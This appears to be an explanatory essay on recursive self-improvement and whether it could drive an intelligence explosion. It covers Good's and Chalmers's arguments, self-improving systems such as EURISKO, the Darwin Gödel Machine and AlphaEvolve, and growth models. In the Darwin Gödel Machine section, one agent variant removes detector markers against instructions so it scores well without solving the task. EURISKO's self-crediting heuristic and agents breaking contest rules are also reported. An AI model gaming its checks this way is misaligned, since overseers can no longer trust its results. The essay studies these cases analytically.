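# Recursive self-improvement as an argument for a rapid intelligence explosion

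## The argument and what it assumes

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones. An intelligence explosion is the rapid escalation of AI capability that this process might cause. The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in 1965, when no machine could do a serious part of AI research. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that AI systems now help write the code for their successors and run experiments on them. Good's speculation has therefore become a question about the pace of current research. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that specialists disagree about the risks and timing of such an explosion, and about whether it is possible at all.

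### Good's argument

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than any person. Since people built the first one, it could design a machine better than itself, and each later machine could do the same. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, that it would leave human intelligence far behind, and that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build it before 2000.

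Good (1959) had already stated the core of this argument six years earlier in a report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, where he wrote that a good enough machine "can be put to work designing an even better machine". He left open whether the result would be a utopia or the extermination of the human race.

Good offered little to connect his claim that a machine "could design better machines" to his claim that "there would unquestionably be an explosion", which is about speed as well as possibility. He did guess at the size of the steps. In a passage quoted by James Barrat in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Good thought it fairly probable that whoever could build a machine of ordinary human intellect could build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost, but he gave no derivation for the figure. J. Storrs Hall argued in 2007 that even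 if people can build an artificial intellect equal to their own, and it can build another equal to itself, it doesn't follow that either can improve itself without limit. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use Good's sentence as their example of a common mistake. They write that the explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if some scarce input limits the loop.

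### How later writers extended it

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, added a claim about speed. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) argues that once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, that progress will include the creation of still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". Vinge supported this with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection tests solutions on living animals, while people can test them in their heads, thousands of times faster. Machines that ran the same simulations much faster would, he argued, open a gap as wide as the one between people and other animals. The analogy makes a large change in pace imaginable, but it covers only one transition, so it cannot show whether later transitions would come faster still.

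Vinge also described how his forecast could fail. Hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex design work required for each new generation of chips. Machines would be very powerful, but there would be no intelligence explosion, because the self-improvement loop would fail at the step where machines take over the design of new machines.

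Eliezer Yudkowsky narrowed the idea to a seed AI, which is designed to improve its own programming and then use the improved programming to improve it again. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), his default case was a single seed AI that becomes superintelligent in an "ultrarapid takeoff" and soon has overwhelming physical power. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits him with the distinction that defines recursive self-improvement, which is that the system must get better at improving itself and not only at some task. AlphaGo Zero, for example, played Go against itself millions of times and, according to Scientific American, came to defeat the earlier versions that had beaten the best human players. This made it far better at Go but no better at designing Go programs.

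The philosopher David Chalmers gives the most careful statement of the argument in *The Singularity* (2010). He distinguishes AI, which is at least as intelligent as a human; AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human; and AI++, which exceeds the most intelligent human by as much as that human exceeds a mouse. The step from AI+ to AI++ uses Good's reasoning. Suppose the first AI+ is more intelligent than its creator by a margin δ. If a system that exceeds its creator by δ can always create a successor that exceeds it by at least δ, then the series reaches AI++ if it continues for enough steps.

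The argument depends on the assumption behind the "if", which Chalmers called the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He thought this the most promising place to attack the argument, and showed how the thesis might fail. Suppose a 10 per cent gain in one generation yields only 5 per cent in the next, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine is better than the last, as Good said, but the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent, so Good's premises can all be true without an explosion occurring.

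Chalmers still found the thesis plausible. He argued that small differences in human design ability seem to make large differences in what people design, since Turing designed the computer while the average person designs nothing of importance. This is suggestive at best, because it compares two people at one moment and gives no rate of return from one generation of designers to the next, which is the quantity the thesis is about. Chalmers's argument also needs the thesis to hold only over the number of steps it takes to get to superintelligence, and only for one type of system that people can build.

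He separated Good's idea from a "speed explosion", in which machines get faster but not more intelligent. Yudkowsky had outlined that version in a 1996 essay, starting from the premise that computing speed doubles with every two years of work. If AI systems do the work, they run twice as fast after two years, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and the next three. An infinite series of doublings would fit within four years. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument assumes that developing a new generation of chips requires only thinking time. Yudkowsky's essay gave 2021 as the date, and he later marked it obsolete. Vinge had said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030.

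### Feedback and acceleration

Positive feedback means that a process's output returns as an input and increases the next output. For example, more rabbits breed more rabbits. If a population of 100 grows by half each year, there are 150 rabbits after one year and 225 after two. The yearly increase keeps growing, but the population still doubles about every twenty months, whatever its size. If grass runs short, the percentage growth rate falls and each doubling takes longer, even though the feedback continues. For the doubling time to keep shrinking, the percentage growth rate would have to rise as the population grew.

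So growth with a feedback loop can slow, hold steady or speed up, depending on the strength of the loop (the equations of growth give the exact boundaries). Cunningham and colleagues note that most technologies arguably have this kind of feedback, and that AI has had it for a long time. Pointing to a loop at an AI company therefore does little to establish whether growth will speed up.

The argument also depends on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers observed that for any measure on which the argument succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled one, perhaps logarithmic, on which it fails. Economists avoid part of this difficulty by measuring how little computing a system needs to reach a given level of capability. This quantity, called algorithmic efficiency, has natural units, but it differs considerably from what Good meant by intelligence. Ord remarks that models built on it describe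 an explosion of efficiency or labour and do not yet model an explosion of intelligence.

Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" for the whole range of AI research, from people doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it. Others want a separate name for the far end of that range. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) reserves "intelligence recursion" for fully autonomous AI research, in which a population of AI systems designs the next generation without people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses the term autonomous recursive self-improvement when AI systems generate, evaluate and implement successive improvements with little human direction. It adds that the loop can run through a whole organisation of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, rather than the single self-rewriting program of the popular picture, so long as what one cycle produces adds to the capacity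 for the next.

The other distinction concerns how long the acceleration lasts. Suppose a laboratory adopts an AI assistant that doubles the output of its researchers. Progress might double in pace and then stay at that pace, or slow again as the easy discoveries run out. In either case, the acceleration is temporary. Acceleration is self-sustaining when AI progress keeps getting faster even if the number of researchers, the supply of chips and every other outside input stop growing. This definition holds those inputs fixed because a company that buys more chips every year may speed up for that reason alone. Even self-sustaining acceleration may eventually end. Cunningham and colleagues allow for growth spurts, in which a loop strong enough to accelerate weakens as some input runs short.

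Full automation makes an intelligence explosion easier to achieve but does not guarantee one. Progress at a fully automated laboratory could slow each year if discoveries grew harder faster than its AI researchers improved. Progress could also accelerate at a laboratory that still employed people for part of the work, provided AI did a large enough part and nothing else held it up. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a study of the path from human-level AI to superintelligence, describes an explosive transition as particularly likely if systems can improve themselves fully autonomously across a wide range of abilities.

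"Intelligence explosion" usually means a fast rise in capability to far beyond the human level, which is how Good and Chalmers used it. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capability that goes to infinity in finite time, which is possible in a mathematical model but not in a physical process.

### The stronger version

A bolder form of the argument adds that improvement will come in leaps, and that outside threats and competition with other improving systems will keep it going. Each claim has defenders, but they are mostly different people.

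Yudkowsky's ultrarapid takeoff is the best-known source for the claim that AI capability will grow in leaps. This claim is easily confused with the claim that capability will grow quickly. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a philosophical critique, divides the singularity hypothesis into a quantity, a claim that the quantity will grow at an accelerating rate, and a claim that this growth will bring a discontinuity in human history. Smooth growth can bring such a discontinuity if it is steep enough, so the claim that capability itself will grow in leaps needs separate support.

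The idea of rivalry comes from research on evolution and on groups of learning agents. In co-evolution, two or more competing systems change, and each alters what the others must adapt to. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024) uses the arms race between cheetah and gazelle as its model. It argues that agents that adapt to one another always face opponents of about their own ability, so they keep learning things that a fixed task would never have taught them. Although the paper otherwise favours this mechanism, it adds a serious qualification. It reports that innovation from arms races alone is limited, because the agents eventually stop meeting anything new.

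When writers discuss threats, most have in mind people under pressure from rivals. Vinge argued that the competitive advantage of automation, whether economic, military or even artistic, is so compelling that a law against it merely ensures that someone else gets there first. Good later took a similar view. His 1965 paper opened by saying that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. In a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat found among Good's papers, he suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction" and wrote that international competition prevents people from stopping the machines from taking over. More recently, *Superintelligence Strategy* describes officials who accept a double-digit risk of losing control because falling behind a rival looks worse.

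*Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* comes closest to joining leaps with threats. It suggests that an AI system would ordinarily prefer slow and safe improvement, but might turn to radical redesign if it were short of time or under threat, since redesign brings bigger gains as well as bigger dangers. None of these works combines leaps, co-evolving rivals and outside threats in one argument. Yudkowsky's scenario, which has the most extreme leaps, involves a single AI and does not require rivals. The stronger version is therefore a composite, and evidence for one part does not automatically support the rest.

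### Six premises

Taken apart, the argument rests on six premises.

1. Capacity: AI systems can do the work of improving AI. Writing code is only some of that work. Someone or something must also choose which experiments to run and judge what came of them, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that an improvement to one component need not make a system a better researcher overall.

2. Returns: further gains do not become too hard to find. This is the proportionality thesis in economic dress. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, according to the research that Cunningham and colleagues cite, steady progress has required ever more research effort, so the premise asks AI to do better than most technologies have done.

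3. Cycle time: the trip round the loop, from one system to the improved successor it helped to build, is short or gets shorter. Ord calls this the generation time and thinks others have neglected it. He shows that growth towards infinity in finite time is impossible unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero, however large the improvement in each round.

4. Inputs: nothing in fixed supply stops the loop. The candidates include human judgement, data, and the computing power that experiments and training consume. Chalmers conceded that most feedback loops in nature run out of steam for want of some resource such as energy, though he expected the energy in sight to last for many generations of AI+.

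5. Transfer: gains at AI research carry over to other abilities. Chalmers imagined one capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming, and another that people care about, such as solving scientific or social problems. The second explodes only if it rises with the first. Cunningham and colleagues raise the same worry about AI systems that become superb at optimising research benchmarks while their broader economic usefulness lags.

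6. Pressure: competition and threats keep the loop running. Chalmers put the question to cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, asking whether the American government might block the development of human-level AI to avoid an explosion. The consensus was that it would not, since a block would only raise the odds that a foreign power got there first.

*What Improves, Who Drives It* (November 2026), a research roadmap, reaches much the same conditions from the engineering side. Its questions for future work are whether gains compound across generations, how long each generation takes, what resources it consumes and whether the results transfer between domains. Capacity, returns, cycle time and inputs determine whether the loop can accelerate, and transfer determines how widely the effects would be felt. The roadmap reasonably omits competitive pressure, which affects whether people,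 or the systems themselves, keep running a loop they could stop. Chalmers expected that if an explosion failed to happen, the cause would probably be a lack of will or a deliberate decision to prevent it.

Strength in one premise can only sometimes offset weakness in another. Weak returns may matter less if the cycle is very quick, and Chalmers noted that a limited rise in intelligence combined with a large rise in speed would produce at least some of the effects of an explosion. A true bottleneck cannot be offset this way, because it limits the whole process however much the other inputs grow. Competitive pressure cannot make up for poor returns either. If rivals put more money and chips into a loop whose gains halve with every generation, progress may well speed up while the spending rises, but because of the spending rather than the self-improvement.

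## How AI systems improve their own code and training

The capacity premise is that AI systems can do the work of improving AI. A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. An AI agent is such a model plus the software around it: written instructions (prompts), some kind of memory, and tools such as a file editor. An AI system can work on any of these parts, the process that produces the weights, or the design of a new model.

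| What changes | What goes in | What comes out | How to test an improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrounding software (tools, prompts, memory) | The agent's code and records of tasks it failed | New code around the same model | Success rate on a fixed set of tasks |
| Training data | Documents, exercises, text from existing models | A cleaner or larger dataset | Train a small model on each dataset and compare the two |
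| Weights | A model, data and a signal that marks good answers | The same network with adjusted weights | Success rate on tasks kept out of training |
| Training algorithm | A training program and the results of past experiments | A changed program | Short training runs, repeated to rule out luck |
| Code that chips run | A working routine and typical inputs | A faster routine with the same output | A timer, plus a comparison with the old output |
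| Design of a successor | All of the above and a compute budget | A new model | A full training run, then broad tests and human judgement |

Some improvements can be tested much more quickly than others. Timing a chip routine shows within minutes whether it runs faster. There is no equally quick test for the design of a successor, because a full training run takes weeks or months and a change that helps a small model may not help a large one.

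Better software around a model can let it do new things, but the model itself stays the same. The essay *recursive self improvement is three different things* calls this "recursive improvement of systems, not of minds" and argues that it could still produce dangerous autonomous agents earlier than people expect.

### EURISKO

Computer scientists have wanted self-improving software since their field began (Yampolskiy, 2015, *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*). Douglas Lenat made one of the first serious attempts in the early 1980s with EURISKO. His earlier program, AM, had explored elementary mathematics using heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "look at the extreme cases of an interesting idea". AM did well at first but slowed as it moved from simple ideas about sets to ideas about numbers, where its heuristics were less useful. Lenat therefore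 designed EURISKO to change its own heuristics.

EURISKO stored each heuristic as a record with many fields, including the conditions for using it, the actions to take and a number for its worth. The program applied its heuristics to a problem and raised the worth of those that led to good results. Since a heuristic was a record like any other, the program could also apply heuristics to heuristics. One heuristic might narrow another that usually failed, or broaden another that usually succeeded. The new heuristic then competed with the old ones for running time.

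The best-known success of Lenat's program EURISKO was in a war game called Traveller, where fleets it helped design won a national tournament in 1981 and again in 1982. Lenat had gone through its results night after night and discarded the bad ideas, and he credited himself with about 60 per cent of the first win and EURISKO with 40 per cent.

One of the first heuristics that EURISKO wrote soon reached almost the highest possible worth score. Lenat didn't understand why until he watched it run and saw that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program found something valuable.

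EURISKO could improve its own rules for improvement, as the argument for an explosion requires, but its gains never accelerated and eventually ran out. Lenat and John Seely Brown later gave part of the reason. AM had written its mathematical ideas as very short programs, and a small random change to one often produced another sensible idea. Heuristics need longer programs, in which a random change usually produces nonsense. EURISKO eased this problem by storing heuristics as records made of small fields, but people had to devise a suitable vocabulary for each new subject. Lenat concluded that such programs knew too little about the world, and in 1984 he turned to Cyc, a project to enter everyday knowledge by hand.

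### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, would make bad changes impossible. It starts with a program for its task, a measure of success called utility, and axioms that describe its hardware, its environment and its own code. One part of the program works on the task while another searches for a proof that switching to a specific new program now would bring more expected utility than continuing to search. When the machine finds such a proof, it makes the switch. It can rewrite any part of itself this way, including the part that searches for proofs.

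According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a feasible version of the Gödel machine was elusive until powerful language-model agents arrived. The versions that followed dropped the requirement to prove that a rewrite would help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) explains why. Even a change that seems sure to help, such as giving a coding agent a tool for running tests, may suit one set-up and confuse an agent that works with another. A proof would have to derive the agent's future success from axioms, and no known axioms predict what a large neural network will do with a new tool on unfamiliar problems. Gödel's incompleteness theorem adds a limit in principle. Any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and "this rewrite would help" may be one of them.

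Trying the tool on a few dozen problems takes far less effort, but the result is weaker because it covers only those problems and may be due to luck.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues built the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites the code of a coding agent and tests each new version on programming problems. The weights of the language model inside the agent do not change.

1. Start an archive with one simple agent, which has a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files.
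2. Choose a parent from the archive. A high score raises an agent's chances and a large number of existing offspring lowers them, but every agent keeps some chance.
3. Give the parent the logs of its own test attempts. It proposes one new feature and then writes that feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. Test the offspring on ten problems. Discard it if it does not run or can no longer edit code, and test the more promising agents on larger sets.
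5. Add the surviving offspring to the archive, even if it scored below its parent, and return to step 2.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the problems from SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real Python projects, up from 20 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14 to 38 per cent on the 50 problems that guided the search, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full set. One would expect the lower final score on the full set, because a search that selects agents on a small sample picks some that did well by luck.

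The agents had found better ways to use the same model. They began to view files by line instead of all at once, make several attempts at a problem, and have another model choose the best attempt. Most of these methods also worked with models not used in the search. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved agent solved 59.5 per cent of SWE-bench problems, compared with 19 per cent for the original agent. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the score rose only from 23 to 33 per cent. The agent that had evolved on Polyglot gained less when it moved to SWE-bench, where it scored 24.5 per cent, up from a starting score of 20 per cent.

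Two comparisons bear directly on self-improvement. In the first, the original agent did all the rewriting instead of later agents taking over, and progress slowed soon after some early gains. This is evidence for the self-improvement loop because it suggests that agents that were better at programming were also better at improving agents. In the second, Zhang and colleagues removed the archive, so each version built on the latest one, and one bad change made every later improvement harder. With the archive, the path to the best agent included two versions that scored worse than their parents.

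None of this demonstrates acceleration. The score cannot pass 100 per cent, the model limits what better tools can achieve, and the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive were fixed. Each run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and incurred significant model fees, and the best agent still fell short of the leading commercial systems. The researchers also assumed that an agent that scores higher on programming problems is better at improving itself. That is reasonable when self-improvement consists of programming, but it would not cover choosing a research direction.

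The system also gamed one of its checks. In a side experiment, the researchers used it to reduce hallucination, in which a model reports things that never happened. Some agents had claimed to run tests they had not run, and a detector caught them by looking for special markers that accompany real tool use. Sakana AI, a company that took part in the work, reported that one variant removed the markers, against explicit instructions, and so got a good score without solving the problem. This closely resembles EURISKO's self-crediting rule. Each program could change its own scoring, which was easier than becoming more capable.

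### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, improved some of the code used to train Gemini, the Google model it runs on. A person supplies a starting program and an evaluator, a program that runs and scores each candidate. As Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) explains, the system then builds a prompt from earlier programs and their scores. Two versions of Gemini, a fast one for breadth and a stronger one for depth, propose changes. The evaluator scores the resulting programs, and a database stores them and selects which ones go into the next prompts.

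The clearest case of feedback comes from the white paper *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), in which an AI system sped up a kernel used to train Gemini. A kernel is a small routine that runs directly on a chip. This one multiplies large grids of numbers, and its speed depends on how it cuts each grid into tiles. The researchers collected real input sizes from Google's engineers, let the system search for a better tiling rule on half of them, and kept the other half for a final test. The new rule made the kernel 23 per cent faster on average than it was with the experts' rule. This cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent, and the work took days of automatic experiments instead of months of engineering.

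Other results came from the same method:

- A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers, on average, 0.7 per cent of all Google's computing power, which would otherwise stand idle. The engineers tested the rule in a simulator, then on recent data that the search had not used, and finally across the company's machines.
- A routine called FlashAttention, in a model that runs on graphics chips, became 32 per cent faster.
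- A circuit in one of Google's own AI chips lost some unnecessary bits. Other design software, working later in the process, independently found the same saving.

In these cases, Google's engineers required a guarantee only that a change would do no harm, and they measured how much it helped. The Gödel machine, by contrast, must prove that a change will help before making it. The tiling rule cannot make the kernel's answers wrong, because it changes only the order of the work, not the mathematics. For FlashAttention, the system compared the old and new code on random inputs, and experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input.

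The kernel figures also show how little of the self-improvement loop AlphaEvolve closed. If making the kernel 23 per cent faster cut training time by 1 per cent, the kernel accounted for only about 5 per cent of that time, and no further speedup to it could save more than that. If the system kept finding 1 per cent savings in other parts of the training code, it would need 69 rounds to halve the training time, or about 17 years at one round every three months. This illustrates the scale of the first step and is not a forecast, since Google can run many searches at once. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and say that improvements take months to reach the next version of AlphaEvolve.

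Training Gemini with less compute does not make it better at finding kernels. The feedback loop strengthens only if Google uses the saved compute for something that does, such as training a larger model or running more experiments. Novikov and colleagues propose improving Gemini more directly by training the next version on the solutions AlphaEvolve finds, so that it learns to produce such solutions without the long search.

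People still did much of the work with AlphaEvolve. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used it for mathematics, found that the experts spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring rules that would steer it to valid solutions. AlphaEvolve can work only on problems for which someone can write an automatic evaluator. An evaluator can measure how fast a kernel runs, but it is much harder to write one that measures how promising a research idea is.

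AlphaEvolve's role has since grown. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a review of its first year, describes the system as a regular tool for designing Google's next AI chips, one of which includes a circuit it proposed. In two days it found better rules for managing a computer's short-term storage, which had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. The review gives no new figure for Gemini's own training. At Meta, a similar system rewrote chip routines to run 1.5 to 2 times as fast on production work, and *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports that development time fell from weeks to hours. As with the Gemini kernel, doubling the speed of one routine helps the whole system only in proportion to the time that routine takes.

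### The research loops of 2026

Later designs let systems change more of their own improvement process. The Darwin Gödel Machine could not alter its own rules for choosing parents. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, Hyperagents (2026) also makes the procedure for modifying agents editable, and improves performance in several domains. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes two other approaches. Live-SWE-Agent writes new tools for itself while working on a software problem. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by a measure of an agent's clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. That measure is more relevant to the argument for an intelligence explosion than an agent's own test score, because an agent can score well and still produce weak descendants.

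All these systems improve the software around a model. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, applied the same kind of loop to training. His program, autoresearch, gives a coding agent the 630 lines of Python that train a small language model. The agent makes a change, trains the model for five minutes and keeps the change if the model's errors fall. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. Together they cut the training time of a larger model by 11 per cent, although Karpathy had thought the code was already well tuned.

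Some critics replied that Google, Microsoft and others had automated such searches for years under the name AutoML. Karpathy answered that those methods were far weaker than his agent, which writes arbitrary code, learns from earlier experiments and can search the internet. The difference matters for the capacity premise because an agent that writes code can change the design of the network, while a search that varies a few settings is limited to the options its designer provided.

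Kahn also points out that the agent tuned a different, much smaller model rather than itself, so its findings did not make it a better researcher. Karpathy expects every leading laboratory to close that gap by having many agents tune small models and then trying the best ideas at increasingly large scales. He calls this "just engineering", but admits that it is far more complex at full size.

Two of these loops ran for several rounds, so one can compare their early and later gains. In the second, a May 2026 experiment, the company Prime Intellect let two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, compete in a public contest to train a small model in as few steps as possible. The agents could change the optimiser (the rule that adjusts the weights during training) and a few related settings. The table gives Karpathy's results and those of Claude Code, which set the record.

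| Loop and round | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy, first round | 2.02 hours | 1.80 hours | 11% |
| Karpathy, second round | 1.80 hours | 1.65 hours | 8% |
| Prime Intellect, first run | 3,500 steps | 3,100 steps | 11% |
| Prime Intellect, new ideas only | 3,100 steps | No improvement | 0% |
| Prime Intellect, second run | 3,100 steps | 3,040 steps | 2% |
| Prime Intellect, third run | 3,040 steps | 2,930 steps | 4% |

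Later rounds gained less than the first and drew partly on outside ideas. Before his second round, Karpathy told the agent to look for inspiration in a project where people had collected improvements for years. adlrocha's *Auto-research* notes that some improvements from one session did not reappear in the next, and quotes Karpathy as saying "These things are fragile." An agent that scores hundreds of experiments on the same test text will keep some changes that only seemed to help.

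Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) is more revealing because the company changed the rules between rounds. In one round every idea had to be new, and neither agent could improve on the baseline. The third run did better than the second, but by then human competitors had overtaken the agents and published their methods, which the agents built on. Claude's final result was 2,930 steps, 2 per cent fewer than the best human result of 2,990. The company concludes that the agents are very good at tuning and combining methods, but struggle to produce new ideas and need human records to keep improving.

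The agents were also not fully autonomous. Prime Intellect's staff intervened about 100 times over two weeks, mostly to check on them, but also when they broke the contest's rules or fixated on one method. Claude Code repeatedly declared the search exhausted and stopped, and in its first run it sat idle for about 22 hours. Codex hardly ever stopped, but could spend hours varying the same few settings. Both kept adding components and seldom tried removing any. A thorough round of removal saved about 20 steps because some of the additions were harmful.

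This record is short, and the company calls it a lower bound on what such agents can do. Other results from 2026 are mixed. *Excited to share these preliminary results on our internal autoresearch system* (CLS, 2026) announced that a single system from the company Recursive had set records in both of these training contests and on tests of chip code, without adjustments for each task. Backlist's *NanoGPT-Bench* entry summarises a test in which Codex, Claude Code and autoresearch had to reproduce months of human progress on a training problem. They recovered 9.3 per cent of it, mostly by tuning settings.

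The falling gains do not refute the argument for an explosion. The agent's discoveries did not improve the agent itself in any of these rounds, so the experiments measured how quickly a researcher of fixed ability uses up a small problem. They also show that 2026 agents could run the experimental part of AI research but still relied heavily on people for ideas.

### The "self" in self-improvement

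Eryk Salvaggio, a critic writing for Tech Policy Press, asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement refers to. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), he observes that today's AI agents are many copies of one trained model, working on tasks that a program can grade. He compares this closed loop to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker, and argues that without fresh input, the copies converge on the same ideas and their output degrades into noise.

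Salvaggio's objection also concerns judgement. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model answers questions that a program can mark and becomes more likely to produce the kind of text that led to right answers. Salvaggio accepts that the resulting abilities are real but doubts that they extend to the rest of research. He cites an experiment from the summer of 2026 in which AI agents received the research questions of unpublished papers and had to design and run their own studies, which the papers' human authors then graded. The agents managed the engineering but did not abandon approaches that had plainly failed.

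The usual reply to the question about the "self" is that the argument does not require one. The forum post *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* distinguishes an easy version from a hard one. In the hard version, a system redesigns itself, keeping its memories and goals but gaining a more efficient mind. In the easy version, AI systems replace human AI researchers and build other, better AI systems. Yudkowsky's seed AI belongs to the hard version, but Good's argument requires only the easy one, since his machine designs a better machine without having to become it. The loop can then include people and machines as well as models, as the broader definitions of recursive self-improvement allow.

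This answers the question of identity but not the objection about judgement. A loop that includes people as well as models and machines can draw new ideas from those people, so it need not end in the howl of feedback Salvaggio describes, but the people also limit its speed. Gemini generated the tiling rule that sped up its own training, but engineers chose the kernel, built the test and deployed the result, and their work adds to the time each cycle takes.

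## When feedback speeds growth up and when it fades

Karpathy's agent did not improve between its two rounds of research. In a working self-improvement loop, the agent would improve between rounds, and whether growth sped up or faded would depend on two opposing tendencies. Discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, but each discovery also increases the number or ability of the AI researchers. The returns premise is that this increase is fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty.

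### The growth equation

A short equation covers the possible outcomes:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when the same capability needs half as much computation. dA/dt is the rate at which A rises, k is a constant that sets the pace, and p is the growth exponent. When A doubles, the rate of progress is multiplied by 2^p. At p = 1, the rate doubles along with A, so A grows by the same percentage every year. That percentage rises over time if p is above 1 and falls if p is below 1.

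Under this equation, each doubling of A takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. In each row of the table, the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Growth exponent p | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | First ten together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 17 months | 24 months | 34 months | 75 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months | 40 months |

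At p = 1.5, the doublings shrink so quickly that infinitely many would fit into about 41 months. The first ten, which multiply efficiency by about 1,000, take all but the last few weeks of that time. At p = 0.5, a better system still speeds up further progress, but the same thousandfold gain takes 75 years.

A loop only slightly above the boundary would be hard to tell from steady exponential growth with noisy data on two or three doublings. At p = 1.1, the first three doublings take 12, 11.2 and 10.4 months, and the first ten take seven and a half years in total.

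Any p above 1 sends A to infinity in a finite time, but Ord shows that this comes from making growth depend on a power of A, and that acceleration alone does not guarantee it. If dA/dt is instead proportional to A log A, growth outruns every exponential but never reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord thinks this form plausible. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each becomes slightly more productive as the others' discoveries spread, in proportion to the logarithm of their number. Their combined output is then proportional to A log A. Ord admits that a little duplication or difficulty would break the pattern, but the example shows that rising growth rates do not prove that a process is heading for infinity. Infinity is even harder to reach once one allows for the time each round of the loop takes. A measure that grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next, 30 per cent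 the month after and so on would never reach it.

The equation cannot describe a halt either, since growth at p = 0.5 keeps slowing but never stops. A ceiling needs another term, as in the logistic equation, dA/dt = kA − kA²/K. While A is small, the subtracted term hardly matters and growth looks exponential, but as A approaches K the two terms cancel and growth stops. Someone who saw only the early years would estimate p at 1 and learn nothing about K. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, accept that returns must eventually fall because AI will meet computational and physical limits, but add that the amount of progress possible before then is uncertain. An estimate of p therefore describes only part of the course of growth, though perhaps a long part.

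### Where the exponent comes from

Most recent work derives p from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995):

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

In this model, A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is a constant for each researcher's productivity. The other two Greek letters stand for two ways research gets less rewarding.

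The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much research speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. Jones's model sets it at 1 or below, because people working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts and have to coordinate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) conservatively estimates that 100 times as much research effort in a year speeds research up only about 30-fold, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.74. This is partly because a field that hires many more people has to accept less able ones. Copies of an AI model do not have this problem, so the paper expects their λ to be closer to 1. But if copies of one model converge on the same ideas, as Salvaggio argues, they may duplicate one another's work more than people do.

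The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides of Jones's equation by A gives the growth rate, δL^λ A^(−β). At β = 1, each doubling of A halves the percentage growth that the same researchers can achieve, and at β = 0.5 it cuts that growth by 29 per cent. AI research has already made some of the easy discoveries, which can't be made again. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, mentions removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of data.

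If the number of researchers stays fixed, Jones's model gives p = 1 − β. That is below 1 whenever ideas get harder to find, so progress slows. Steady growth needs a growing number of researchers, and Jones suggested that technology had made this possible by allowing the population to rise.

AI could supply a workforce much faster. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, C. If AI systems become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many of them, so the amount of AI labour is L = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

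dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

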